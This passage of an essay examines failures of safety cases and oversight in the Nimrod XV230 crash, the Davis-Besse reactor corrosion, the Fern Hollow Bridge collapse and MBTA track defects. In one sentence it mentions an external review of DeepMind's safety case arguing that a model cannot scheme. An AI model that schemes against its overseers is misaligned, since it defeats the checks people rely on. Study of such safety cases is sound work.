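After the review came out, BAE Systems said in an e-mailed statement, "The cause of the accident will never finally be determined". QinetiQ said it wanted time to digest the report and would seek to learn from all of it. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash [includes company responses]* quotes both companies. BAE was partly right, because Haddon-Cave could identify only a probable source for the fuel. But neither company's statement addresses his findings about the handover meetings, which would hold even if XV230 had never crashed.

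Baber had been more direct at the inquest. He said that the hazard assessment contained mistakes and that a correct one could have identified the fault, Army Technology reports. He said that putting fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot air pipe was a "fundamental design flaw". On the day the review appeared, Defence Secretary Bob Ainsworth apologised again to all those involved, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD responds to publication of Nimrod review* (2009).

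The coroner had recommended that the ministry ground the Nimrods until it had made certain repairs. Haddon-Cave thought the recommendation rested on a misunderstanding of ALARP. He had seen nothing during his review that affected the fleet's immediate airworthiness, and would have issued an urgent interim report if he had.

### Safety cases that nobody could use

Haddon-Cave listed a dozen faults in military safety cases generally. Many were enormously long and hard to understand, sometimes because the consultants wanted a thick document to justify their invoice. Minor hazards got as much attention as catastrophic ones. Safety cases for old aircraft often consisted of design documents from decades earlier and ignored wear and age. The people writing them also set out to argue that an aircraft was safe, which is what the customer wanted to hear, when they should have looked for reasons why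 it might not be.

None of the aircrew or engineers at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, had helped to write the safety case, and very few knew that it existed.

Audits didn't correct these faults, because auditors tended to check how people had produced a safety case rather than whether its argument was right. The same problem had come up at Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where a former railway inspector said that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and did not check what was happening on the ground. They seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. Such an auditor could have confirmed that the Nimrod had a hazard log, a safety management plan and the required signatures without learning that H73 was open.

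In his speech, Haddon-Cave also recommended an article by Tim Kelly of the University of York on the traps that people fall into when they write safety cases. One trap is to assert in a diagram that all identified hazards have acceptable mitigations, and to cite the hazard log as proof, when the entries in the log may be less clear-cut. Because no system is absolutely safe, Kelly and his colleague John McDermid wanted safety cases to argue instead that the risks are under control, and to conclude with where the system still needs work. A Nimrod safety case written that way would have listed H73 as unresolved in its conclusion.

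Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable" when people use them properly. He proposed to rename them "risk cases", so that authors would stop assuming the aircraft were safe, and to make them short and easy to understand. Each type of aircraft would have one risk case and one risk register for its whole life. The regulator and the armed services would write and maintain them instead of hiring industry to do it, and front-line crews and maintainers would have a major role.

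### What the government changed

In December 2009, Ainsworth told the House of Commons how the government was carrying out the review's recommendations. UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) summarises his plans under three headings: a new military aviation authority, changes to airworthiness management, and the ministry's relationship with industry. The Military Aviation Authority was set up in April 2010.

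The government rejected the new name. The authority's manual *MASSC Issue 3* still uses the term "safety case", but it has a chapter on common pitfalls that uses the Nimrod as its example. Beyond aviation, Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, gives its inspectors a guide to safety cases with an appendix on the Nimrod shortcomings. A later Ministry of Defence procedure has a section on what to do if a safety case concludes that a system is not safe enough. This section is useful because people who write a safety case expecting to conclude that the system is safe are likely to reach that conclusion.

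Bringing the work in-house would not by itself have saved XV230, because the ministry's own project team rated hazard H73 "Tolerable". Involving front-line maintainers might have helped more, since they knew how the aircraft leaked in practice.

### Would a stricter rule on signatures have been enough?

An obvious lesson from the Nimrod is that nobody should sign the overall conclusion of a safety case while a serious hazard is open. But in 2004, H73 was unclassified as well as open, so on paper nobody had yet established that it was serious. The rule would have stopped the signature only if every unclassified hazard counted as serious until somebody showed otherwise. The signatories would also have needed to see the list of open hazards themselves, because they could not rely on BAE's presenters to tell them about it.

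Even this stronger rule would only have delayed the sign-off. Once the project team had rated H73 "Tolerable", the log no longer showed an unresolved serious hazard, and the team could have signed. The rule might even have encouraged the mistaken rating, because a team with a deadline and dozens of unfinished entries has a reason to choose the rating that lets it finish, just as a landlord has a reason to prefer a C3 to a C2.

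| Rule | At the 2004 handover | After the "Tolerable" rating |
|---|---|---|
| No signature while a serious hazard is open | Signature allowed, because H73 has no class | Signature allowed |
| The same, but unclassified hazards count as serious | Signature blocked, if the signatories see the list | Signature allowed |
| The same, and an outsider checks the evidence for every rating | Signature blocked | Signature blocked, if the outsider rejects the rating |

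The last rule is the most likely to work, but it depends on an outside reviewer who checks the safety case properly. QinetiQ was supposed to be independent, but it signed off the safety case without reading it. A competent reviewer would have inspected the compartment on the aircraft and asked what kept leaking fuel away from the duct and what would put out a fire there. The compartment had no fire suppression system, and the safety case did not address this.

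A rule about open entries cannot deal with a hazard that has no entry. Haddon-Cave wrote that the safety case "missed the key dangers", and that proper work would have identified fire risks including the duct and the refuelling equipment. *DesCert* (2022), a report on designing systems to be easier to certify, attributes this to complexity, because no evaluator would have the resources to find all the flaws in a safety case that covered every possible failure in full detail. On this view, the Nimrod's safety case distracted its readers from the simple requirement to keep fuel and ignition sources apart everywhere except in the engine's combustion chamber. Evaluators can check that requirement without estimating probabilities, and the duct would have failed it. But it is easier to pick the right simple requirement after an accident than before one, and a shorter safety case could leave out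 the one that matters.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for a more rigorous kind of safety case, asks authors to search systematically for "defeaters", reasons why their argument might be wrong, and to record each one in the safety case with its answer. They can also write a countercase, which argues that the system is not safe. For the Nimrod, a countercase would have given somebody the job of arguing that 30 years of flying did not make the duct safe. Outside reviewers also help against wishful thinking, but they usually arrive only near the end. An unanswered defeater is much like an open hazard. Reviewers now also find unanswered defeaters in AI developers' safety cases, as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports.

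A refusal to sign must also have consequences. The Nimrods had flown for more than three decades without a signed safety case, and they could have kept flying while H73 stayed open. To protect the crew of XV230, the rule would have needed to specify interim restrictions, such as a ban on air-to-air refuelling or on using the duct, and who had the authority to impose them.

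## The Davis-Besse reactor and colour-coded oversight

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear power plants, has rated them in four colours since April 2000. A single bad colour triggers extra inspections. The Davis-Besse plant in Oak Harbor, Ohio, had received only green ratings, the best, when workers discovered in March 2002 that acid had eaten through the thick steel lid of its reactor vessel. Only a thin steel lining still held in the cooling water. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, calls this the most serious safety issue at a US commercial nuclear plant since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

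### How the colours work

The NRC's rating system, the Reactor Oversight Process, uses performance indicators reported by plant owners and findings from NRC inspectors. The indicators include unplanned power changes, failures of important systems and leaks of reactor coolant. The NRC gives each indicator and finding a colour. Green means that performance is acceptable, while white, yellow and red stand for increasingly serious problems. The NRC uses a table called the action matrix to decide how to respond to the colours.

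Green results can't make up for a white one, as under an automatic-fail rule, but a white result first leads to closer inspection, and the plant doesn't have to shut down immediately.

The leakage indicator shows how this works. Davis-Besse's licence allowed one gallon a minute of "unidentified" leakage, meaning coolant that escapes from a place nobody has located. The indicator stays green up to half that limit. At 0.8 gallons a minute it would be white, and the NRC would send inspectors to check whether the owner had dealt with the root cause. At 0.2 gallons a minute it would be green, although the plant would be losing

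0.2 × 60 × 24 = 288 gallons a day.

A stricter rule covers the pressure boundary, which consists of the reactor vessel, its lid and the other parts that hold in the pressurised coolant. No leak through the metal of this boundary is acceptable, however small, and a plant that finds one must shut down. Until the owner finds such a leak, it counts as unidentified, so a plant can have a forbidden leak and a green indicator at the same time.

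### The hole in the vessel head

The lid, or vessel head, weighs 80 tons. Dozens of metal tubes called nozzles pass through it for the control rods, which help regulate the nuclear reaction. The cooling water underneath contains boric acid, which also helps control the reaction. If a nozzle cracks, water can leak out onto the head. The water usually flashes to steam and leaves dry crystals that do little harm, but if it stays liquid, the acid quickly corrodes the head's carbon steel.

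The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, which an internal team completed in September 2002, says that tests of leaking nozzles had produced corrosion rates of about 4 inches a year. Davis-Besse refuelled every two years, so at that rate the acid could eat through about 8 inches of steel between refuellings, more than the 6.63-inch thickness of the vessel head.

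In March 2002, workers were repairing a cracked nozzle when it tipped sideways. More than six inches of steel should have held it in place. Beside the nozzle they found a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches that reached down to the stainless steel lining. The lining was less than a third of an inch thick and was meant to resist corrosion, not to hold back water at over 2,000 pounds per square inch. It had begun to bulge and showed signs of cracking.

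If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost its coolant, and if the emergency cooling had also failed, the core would probably have melted. Public Citizen's *NRC Issues Second-Most Severe Finding for Safety Violation to FirstEnergy* (2003), a statement by an advocacy group, reports that the NRC later cited the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, for failing to fix serious defects in the emergency cooling system.

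### Four warning signs

The leak had left traces around the plant for years, and both FirstEnergy and the NRC had records of them.

| Sign | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Unidentified leakage | It rose from about 0.06 gallons a minute to a peak of 0.8 in 1999, then settled at 0.15 to 0.25 after a valve repair | Plant staff, who measured it, and NRC inspectors |
| Air coolers | Boric acid clogged them, and workers cleaned them 28 times between November 1998 and May 2001 | The engineer who ordered the cleaning, and an NRC branch chief, who noted it in his logbook |
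| Filters on radiation monitors | Staff had changed them monthly, but from late 1998 sometimes had to change them daily. Rust appeared on them in 1999 | Plant staff, who had a laboratory analysis, and NRC inspectors, who mentioned the rust in their reports |
| Vessel head | Staff found boric acid on it at the refuellings of 1996, 1998 and 2000 | Plant engineers, who filed reports, and the NRC's senior resident inspector, who knew of the deposits in 2000 |

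FirstEnergy mostly treated the symptoms. Its staff washed the coolers so often that they scheduled other jobs around the cleaning. They brought in air filters to catch the rust, moved the points where the monitors sampled the air, and bypassed a cartridge that kept clogging. In November 1999 the NRC granted the company's request to relax a rule that could force a shutdown when the monitors were out of service.

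Some of the signs had innocent explanations. A relief valve was leaking, and repairing it in 1999 cut the leakage sharply, but the rate stayed well above its old level. Staff blamed the acid on the vessel head on leaks from joints above it, even though they had found no such leaks in 1996 and only minor ones in 1998. They also took the reddish-brown colour of the deposits to mean that the acid was old, when they should have recognised it as a sign that steel was rusting.

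Staff tried to clean the head during the April 2000 refuelling. After one day, somebody took the equipment away without consulting the engineer in charge, and the head went back onto the reactor on schedule with acid still on it. FirstEnergy's quality auditors nevertheless praised the engineers for "noteworthy persistence" in making sure the head was thoroughly cleaned. The NRC task force learned that the auditors had relied on a written report and had not looked at the head, watched the cleaning or seen the videotapes.

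### Why the plant stayed green

No indicator measured corrosion of the vessel head. The leakage indicator came closest, but it stayed in the green band after the new system started. Leakage had peaked at 0.8 gallons a minute in 1999, a year earlier. If the system had been running then, the indicator would have turned white and the NRC would have sent inspectors to look for the cause. They might not have found the cracked nozzle, because the relief valve accounted for most of the leakage that year and they might have been satisfied once FirstEnergy had repaired it.

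NRC inspectors wrote numerous findings about Davis-Besse under the new system, all of them green, but none concerned the leakage or the control of boric acid. According to GAO, inspectors had mentioned leakage, acid and rust in several reports before 2000. Under the new system they could report only issues of more than minor significance, and leakage below the limit didn't qualify. The task force thought that some of the plant's failings should have qualified as findings even under this rule.

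The summaries that NRC staff used also left out much of the detail. Five consecutive inspection reports in 1999 discussed the leakage, but only two entries from them reached the list that managers used to assess the plant, and both complimented FirstEnergy. In 2001 an NRC team examining how the plant dealt with its problems chose its cases from a list of one-line descriptions. According to one, an inspection of the reactor flange had "indicated boric acid leakage from the weep holes", which are openings near the base of the structure on top of the head. The full report described red-brown deposits up to an inch and a half thick, about 15 gallons in all, and included photographs. The team didn't select this case. Plant staff wrote thousands of such reports a year, so the team could not have read them all, but a better description might have drawn its attention to this one.

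Nobody put the signs together, although the resident inspectors, who worked at the plant full time, knew most or all of them by the spring of 2000. The NRC task force listed what someone would have needed to know: the plant had been leaking for years from an unknown source, carbon steel was corroding somewhere, and there was acid on the vessel head that leaking joints could not explain.

By judging each sign separately, they underestimated the danger, as a small calculation shows. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that acid is eating into the vessel head, and that each of three signs is ten times as likely to appear if it is. One sign raises the chance to about 1%, which an inspector might reasonably ignore. If the signs are independent, all three multiply the odds by 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000, raising the chance to about 50%. The real signs were not fully independent, because one leaking valve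 could have both raised the leakage rate and clogged the coolers. But the valve could not explain the rust, and the signs continued after it was repaired.

Davis-Besse differs from the cantaloupe plant, where good marks elsewhere outweighed serious deficiencies. A rule against averaging could not have helped at Davis-Besse, because there was no white, yellow or red result for an average to hide. The system had no indicator for the damage, and no step at which someone considered whether several minor observations were signs of a single problem.

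The plant's good reputation also reduced the chance of finding the hole. GAO reports that the NRC regarded FirstEnergy as a "good performer", discussed its plant less at assessment meetings and inspected it less. The regional office was short-staffed and busy with plants that had worse records. Outside reviewers did not connect the symptoms either, though some noted Davis-Besse's long history of leaks.

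### How the NRC and FirstEnergy settled on a shutdown date

In the spring of 2001, inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina revealed cracks running around several nozzles. Such cracks are more dangerous than lengthwise ones because the nozzle can break off. In August the NRC asked the owners of the most susceptible reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. The inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy wanted to do it after 31 March 2002, when Davis-Besse was due to stop for refuelling anyway.

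The evidence against waiting was strong. By the end of November, cracked nozzles had turned up at every other reactor from the same manufacturer, and all but one had the more dangerous kind of crack. NRC staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down, which would have been unusual. GAO counted only one such order to an operating plant in the NRC's 28-year history, issued in 1987 after control room staff at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania had fallen asleep on duty.

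The NRC never issued the Davis-Besse order. After weeks of discussion, it agreed to let the plant run until 16 February if FirstEnergy took extra precautions and then examined every nozzle.

GAO found that the NRC had no guidance for deciding when to shut a plant down, so staff used the guidance for licence changes instead. They first concluded that the plant failed several of the safety factors, then allowed it to delay shutting down without recording why they had changed their minds. The NRC gave no written rationale for more than a year. GAO's consultants judged the NRC's estimate of the accident risk too low, and the estimate included no uncertainty analysis. Even so, it exceeded the risk that the NRC generally accepted.

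The NRC's own inspector general went further in December 2002. According to the construction magazine ENR, he reported that staff had allowed the delay largely because they worried about what a shutdown would cost FirstEnergy. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, replied for a unanimous Commission in *Report on NRC’s Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel* (Meserve, 2003). He accepted one of the five findings in part and called the rest "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". The dispute is hard to settle because staff did not write down their reasons in November 2001.

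The compromise may have mattered more than the negotiators realised, as they were arguing about cracked nozzles and did not suspect a hole in the vessel head. In 2004 the NRC published a preliminary estimate that the plant could have run for another 2 to 13 months after 16 February before the head failed. FirstEnergy's preferred shutdown date was about six weeks later than 16 February, which would have been roughly two weeks before the head failed if the shortest estimate was right.

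### Disputes about the blame

The task force concluded that the damage was preventable. It blamed FirstEnergy for neglecting safety problems, the NRC and the industry for failing to follow up on earlier leaks at other plants, and the NRC for not putting together the information it had. The industry and the NRC had considered this kind of corrosion in 1993. They decided that plant staff would notice the acid during routine inspections long before it did serious damage, but the NRC never checked whether those inspections worked.

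Money and staffing also contributed. Between 1991 and 2001, Davis-Besse's engineering budget fell by almost 60% after inflation, and its engineering staff fell from 218 to 123. Some employees did not report problems because managers often assigned whoever raised a problem to solve it.

The NRC accepted more blame for its inspections than for the shutdown decision. Bell (2004), in *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry*, notes that the agency's own memorandum described its work during the 2000 refuelling as evidence of an "institutional failure". But NRC (2004) objected to a draft of the GAO report as unbalanced, arguing that a regulator has to rely heavily on plant owners for complete and accurate information. This argument has some merit, since FirstEnergy recorded that workers had cleaned the vessel head when they had not finished. But it doesn't explain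 why inspectors failed to act on the rust and leakage, which they knew about.

The NRC's inspection team had concluded that the corrosion went unnoticed for at least four years. In 2007 the NRC learned of an analysis that FirstEnergy had commissioned from the consultancy Exponent for an arbitration with its insurer. According to the analysis, which contradicted the company's own earlier investigation, the large cavity could have formed in as little as a few weeks. If so, a thorough cleaning in 2000 might have revealed no hole. On either account, the acid and rust had been signs of a leak since the late 1990s.

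### What changed after 2002

The plant stayed shut for two years while FirstEnergy replaced the vessel head and brought in new managers. The shutdown and repairs cost about $640 million, more than half of it for electricity bought from elsewhere. A normal refuelling cost about $60 million. The NRC allowed the plant to restart in March 2004.

The task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. The NRC required owners to examine vessel heads more thoroughly. It also trained inspectors to detect corrosion and leaks, and changed its reviews of safety culture so that it would learn sooner when a plant stopped putting safety first.

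Two of the recommendations directly address the weaknesses of the colours. One asked the NRC to consider an indicator for leaks that a plant has identified but not corrected, based on their number, duration and rate. A small leak would then look worse every month it went unrepaired. The other asked for longer-term follow-up of issues that had not become findings, which would let an inspector return to the rust on the filters without first proving it was significant.

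GAO still thought that the NRC lacked a way to spot declining safety early, and recommended that it develop one. The NRC refused, arguing that this would involve it in managing the plants. GAO answered that the NRC could analyse changes in an owner's performance without telling the owner how to run the plant.

### The inspection cuts of 2026

The Commission voted on 25 March 2026 to reduce its routine inspections. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, this decision, changes from 2025 and proposed security changes together cut baseline inspection hours by 38%. *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, calls the revisions the most substantial since the process began and puts the cut in security inspection resources at 50%. The changes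 follow the ADVANCE Act of 2024 and a May 2025 executive order in which President Trump told the NRC to reduce "unnecessary burdens".

The NRC defends the changes by saying that plants have performed better since 2000, and that new technology and 25 years of experience allow inspectors to concentrate on the greatest risks. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said in an NRC press release that the changes "right-size our oversight program". Weaver voted for them, arguing in *Commissioner Weaver’s Comments on SECY-26-0014* that they would make the agency more efficient and keep oversight effective.

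Critics doubt that plants can safely do more of the checking themselves. An unnamed NRC employee quoted in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* (Nilsen, 2026) said, "We have found stuff the plants did not find". Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, pointed to Japan, where self-inspections had overlooked safety problems before the Fukushima meltdown. NRC officials told CNN, which published the article, that the cuts would not affect resident inspectors.

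Davis-Besse partly supports both sides. Its resident inspectors already had most of the evidence, so more hours would not have helped unless they had also known what the rust and boric acid meant. But a plant's good record is a weak reason to inspect it less, because the NRC thought well of Davis-Besse throughout the years when acid was corroding the reactor vessel head.

How the NRC cuts its procedures may matter as much as the number of hours. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026) reports that the NRC is eliminating some inspection procedures and moving their most risk-significant parts into others. The agency lost useful advice when it made a similar change in 2000. The NRC task force found that an older procedure had included an instruction to look for boric acid and rust while walking through a plant, and that its replacement left this out. In September 2001,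 six months before workers found the hole, the NRC also cancelled its only procedure devoted to boric acid corrosion because inspectors rarely used it.

According to an NRC staff paper, the 2026 revisions also change the test for whether an issue is more than minor, which determines whether inspectors document it as a finding. A stricter test would save time on trivial matters, but it could also remove the written records that a later inspector would need to connect several small signs.

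The NRC commissioners have told their staff to assess the combined effects of these and other regulatory changes, with completion planned for December 2028. In a letter dated 18 September, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questioned whether the NRC had adequately evaluated those effects and asked it to justify each change that weakened or removed a requirement.

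## The Fern Hollow Bridge and its repeated recommendations

The Fern Hollow Bridge carried Forbes Avenue over part of Frick Park in Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania. At about 6:37 a.m. on 28 January 2022, it fell about 100 feet into the park with a bus and four other vehicles on it. Another vehicle drove off the edge as the bridge collapsed. Two people suffered serious injuries, but nobody died. Traffic was lighter than usual because of the weather and school delays.

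Inspectors had reported holes in the bridge's steel legs since at least 2005 and recommended repairs since 2007, but the city, which owned the bridge, never repaired the legs. At Davis-Besse, by contrast, nobody had connected the signs of damage. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gives the full history in *Collapse of the Fern Hollow Bridge* (2024).

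### What bridge inspectors record

American inspectors rate a bridge's deck, superstructure and substructure separately on a scale from 0 (failed) to 9 (excellent). A 5 is "fair" and a 4 is "poor". A 3 means local failures are possible, and a 2 means the bridge may have to close unless someone watches it closely. The lowest of the three ratings determines whether the whole bridge counts as good, fair or poor.

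Inspectors also grade individual elements, such as the legs, from condition state 1 (good) to 4 (severe). An element in state 4 needs a structural review, in which engineers work out how much strength the bridge has lost.

In Pennsylvania, each recommended repair gets a priority code from 0 to 5. Code 0 repairs are due within seven days, code 1 repairs within six months, and code 2 repairs within the routine inspection interval, which was 24 months for this bridge. Codes 3 to 5 cover work that can wait for the normal schedule or for funds.

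The load rating is a calculation of the heaviest vehicle the bridge can safely carry in its present condition. If the result is too low for normal traffic, the owner must post a weight limit, or close the bridge if the result is below 3 tons.

### Sixteen years of reports

Each leg had two thick steel flanges joined by a thinner plate, the web, with smaller plates called stiffeners to keep the web from buckling. The legs were made of weathering steel, which needs no paint because it forms a protective layer of rust, as long as it can dry out between wettings. Because the drains were clogged, water ran down the legs and wet debris piled up at the bottom, so the protective layer never formed there.

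| Inspection | Superstructure | What inspectors found | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 5, fair | Holes of up to 2 by 4 inches in the southwest leg, with water draining onto it | Inspectors recommended cleaning the drains |
| 2007 | 5 | Some stiffeners rusted through | Inspectors recommended reinforcing them (code 2) |
| 2009 | 5 | More holes, but clear drains | The city had replaced the downspouts. It postponed a rust-proof coating for the legs and never applied it |
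| 2011 | 4, poor | Three-inch holes, and some drains clogged again | Nobody carried out the extra inspection due in 2012 |
| 2013 | 4 | A hole of 11 by 11 inches, and stiffeners rusted through on all four legs | Inspectors asked for an urgent stability analysis, which led to a 26-ton weight limit in 2014 |
| 2014 | 4 | Water and chloride speeding up the corrosion | Inspectors warned about drainage but recommended no repairs |
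| 2015 | 4 | Holes of 12 by 12 inches | Inspectors recommended repairs again |
| 2017 and 2018 | 4 | Damaged weight-limit signs, and a brace between two legs nearly severed, then severed | The city corrected the signs and removed the brace |
| 2019 and 2020 | 4 | All four legs in state 4, "severe" | Nobody carried out a structural review |
| 2021 | 4 | Five stiffeners rusted through on each leg | Inspectors recommended repairs (code 2). The bridge fell four months later |

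The recommendation to repair the legs appeared in every report from 2007 to 2021 except the one from 2014, twelve in all. The collapse began at the tie plate, a steel plate that held the two flanges together near the foot of the southwest leg. Much of the plate had corroded to about an eighth of its original thickness.

### Rated "poor", like 43,000 others

From 2011 the bridge's overall rating was already bad, so it did not hide the defect as the 96% score did at Jensen Farms. But about 7% of American bridges are in the "poor" class, and the national inventory lists more than 615,000, which makes

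0.07 × 615,000 ≈ 43,000 poor bridges.

A rating of "poor" describes how far a bridge has deteriorated since it was new, and does not mean the bridge is unsafe. A city with several bridges rated "poor" could not tell from the rating which one to repair first.

The rating was also too high. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), which oversees the states' inspection programmes, concluded after the collapse that the superstructure deserved a 3 or even a 2. Investigators asked an engineer who had signed several of the reports why the rating never fell below 4, even though the reports described the legs as "poor to critical". He replied that inspectors "were always told not to base the overall rating on one condition". The national system uses the lowest rating among a bridge's main components rather than an average, but this advice reintroduced averaging within the superstructure, where one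 rating covered the legs, girders, floor beams and drains.

A lower rating might not have closed the bridge either. In 2017 the FHWA identified 120 bridges in Mississippi that had a rating of 2 for the superstructure or substructure and were still open to traffic. It planned to visit only a sample, but four of the first six needed closing or repair, so it widened the review. The governor eventually declared a state of emergency, and 378 bridges closed. The low ratings were already in the federal inventory, but they had little effect until officials checked the bridges in person.

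### The mistakes in the load rating

Only the load rating could have triggered a mandatory closure of the Fern Hollow Bridge. An engineering firm calculated it in 2014 and arrived at the 26-ton limit. The NTSB found three errors in the calculation, all of which made the bridge seem stronger than it was.

The firm assumed 3 inches of asphalt on the deck, the figure in the inspection report. After the collapse, investigators measured almost twice that. With the measured asphalt, the bridge's own weight was 17.2% higher than in the firm's calculation.

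The firm also overestimated how well the legs would resist buckling. It assumed that they could not rotate at either end and had firm support from the sides. By then the original braces had rusted, and the steel cables that the city had installed as a stopgap gave much less support. A textbook formula shows why this matters. A slender column buckles at a load of

P = π²EI / (KL)²,

where E is the stiffness of the material, I depends on the shape of the cross-section, L is the length, and K is a factor for how firmly the ends are held. K is 0.5 if neither end can rotate and 1 if both rotate freely. An engineer who uses 0.5 when the right value is 1 overestimates the buckling load four times over. The firm's error was of this kind, though not necessarily of this size.

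The third error was that the firm averaged the steel missing from the holes over the whole length of the leg. Suppose a 100-inch steel strip has lost 87.5% of its thickness over a 10-inch stretch. Its average loss is 8.75%, so this method treats it as a uniform strip with about 91% of its steel. But the strip will break at the thin stretch, where only 12.5% of the thickness remains. Averaging is acceptable for judging how a leg behaves as a whole, but it cannot predict a failure at one corroded spot, which is how the bridge fell.

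Correcting any one of the errors would have lowered the load rating, and correcting all three would have brought it below 3 tons, requiring the city to close the bridge. The bus on the bridge that morning weighed about 22 tons, within the posted limit.

It is less clear when the bridge should have closed. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette quotes NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy as saying that with a correct calculation in 2014, it "would have, should have been closed". But the same article gives the three-ton figure for the time of the collapse. Investigators measured the asphalt in 2022 and couldn't establish how long it had been so thick, because the city had kept poor paving records and had resurfaced the bridge in 2017. The case for closure is stronger for 2019 and later, when inspectors put all four legs in state 4. They still did not recommend a new load rating.

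### Why nobody repaired the legs

The city owned the bridge and was responsible for its upkeep, and code 2 gave it 24 months to make the repair. But the city had no schedule for cleaning the bridge's drains and no crew of its own to do it. From 2019 it had a contractor available for bridge repairs, but it used the contract for urgent structural problems on other bridges. The first deadline for work on the legs passed in 2009. Later reports repeated the recommendation with the same code, which in effect gave the city another 24 months each time.

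The Pennsylvania Department of Transportation (PennDOT) hired the inspectors and received their reports, but its tracking system produced reports only on repairs with codes 0 and 1. PennDOT's assistant chief bridge engineer told investigators that a code 2 item would "fall off of any type of report". The inspectors saw on every visit that the holes were still there, but they could only recommend the repair again. When the city was late with code 1 work on the signs, this led to more inspections.

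PennDOT could not order the city to repair a bridge. It could close a bridge or lower its weight limit, but no rule required it to do either when a repair was overdue. It would have been better to require a new load rating whenever a structural repair missed its deadline, with a temporary weight limit until engineers finished the rating. Closing every bridge with an overdue code 2 repair would be too drastic, and would give owners a reason to press inspectors for a code 3.

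The code was probably wrong. Engineers call a steel part "fracture-critical" if it is under tension and its failure would probably bring down all or part of the bridge. From 2009, PennDOT's manual listed corrosion holes in fracture-critical girders as an example of code 0. The legs met this definition of fracture-critical, but the inspection plans left them out because the engineer who signed the 2016 plan believed they were only under compression. As with hazard H73 on the Nimrod, the paperwork did not show how serious the defect was.

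The NTSB concluded that the right label would probably have led to a code 0 and prompted action within seven days. The case of the severed brace suggests that action could have taken longer. Inspectors raised the brace to code 0 in September 2018. In December a resident posted a photograph, apparently of the same brace, on Twitter and asked whether anyone was keeping an eye on it. By the resident's account, the city removed it within a couple of weeks. That was about three months late. The city did eventually act on all four of the items that inspectors had coded 0 since 2005, but it finished almost none of the code 2 repairs.

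### Recommendations and responses

The NTSB named the city's failure to act on the repeated recommendations as the main reason for the corrosion that brought the bridge down. It listed the poor inspections, the incomplete list of fracture-critical parts, the incorrect load rating and PennDOT's weak oversight as contributing causes. Its summary, *Maintenance and Oversight Failures Led to 2022 Pittsburgh Bridge Collapse*, also criticises federal oversight.

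The FHWA grades each state's inspection programme on 23 measures, and it had rated Pennsylvania fully compliant on load ratings for four consecutive years. In the year of the collapse, it examined files for 19 bridges in two other parts of the state and found that seven load ratings were inaccurate, rested on invalid assumptions or lacked proper documentation. None of the 23 measures covers whether owners make ordinary repairs.

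The report made 11 new recommendations. The NTSB asked the FHWA to have owners recheck which parts of similar bridges are fracture-critical, and to review load ratings on badly deteriorated ones. The recheck seems justified, because investigators found the same mistake about the legs on one of ten similar bridges in Pennsylvania. The NTSB also asked the city to keep proper paving records, and PennDOT to evaluate the city's reforms and publish yearly totals of recommended repairs, so that the public could see whether owners complete them. Totals can show a growing backlog, but not which bridge has holes in its legs. A list for each bridge, like the repair plans published for garment factories in Bangladesh, would be more useful to residents.

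CBS News reports that the city's administration, which had taken office days before the collapse, said it was not responsible for the bridge's condition but was stepping up inspections and repairs. In the year to July 2023, the city spent $1.267 million on inspecting and repairing its bridges, more than it spent from 2018 through 2021 combined. It also commissioned new load ratings. It closed the Charles Anderson Bridge in February 2023 after one of these ratings, and others led to lane restrictions on two more bridges.

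PennDOT said it had already carried out many of the recommendations. It told its districts to check whether any repairs coded 2 on weathering-steel bridges should have been coded 0 or 1. An independent engineer must now review the inspection report of every bridge rated 4 or worse. The threshold used to be 3.

The FHWA had earlier acted on a recommendation in the interim report *Improving the Identification, Prioritization, and Completion of Follow-up Actions on Bridges* (2023). In July 2023 it told states to identify their weathering-steel bridges and finish the necessary repairs on the worst of them by December 2024. The NTSB closed the recommendation as acceptably answered in February 2024, ten months before the repairs were due. The closure fit the recommendation, which asked only for a process, but it is not evidence that anyone had repaired a bridge. In a letter about the new recommendations,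 NTSB (2024) asked the FHWA to reply within 90 days.

### Track defects on Boston's subway

An auditor can also test directly whether an organisation repairs the defects it knows about. The Massachusetts Office of the State Auditor's *Audit of the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority* (2025) did this for the MBTA, which runs Boston's subway, covering 2021 and 2022. It concluded that the MBTA had not ensured that staff followed its own maintenance standards when dealing with track defects. It also found that the MBTA did not consistently record subway car defects whose repair had been postponed, and sometimes gave them the wrong severity codes.

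The auditor recommended that the MBTA link each defect code to its repair standard and have managers review whether repairs are on time. It also recommended that inspectors record the condition of known defects at each return visit. Some defects require trains to slow down until they are repaired, and the auditor wanted the MBTA to document these speed limits and make sure that trains obey them. A speed limit protects passengers before a defect is repaired, much as a correct weight limit would have done in Pittsburgh.

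Others had already pointed to the same weakness. WBUR (2023) reported that a review had found inspectors did not always verify earlier track defects on later visits. In its *2023 Triennial Audit*, the Massachusetts Department of Public Utilities told the MBTA to set up a method for tracking defects "through resolution".

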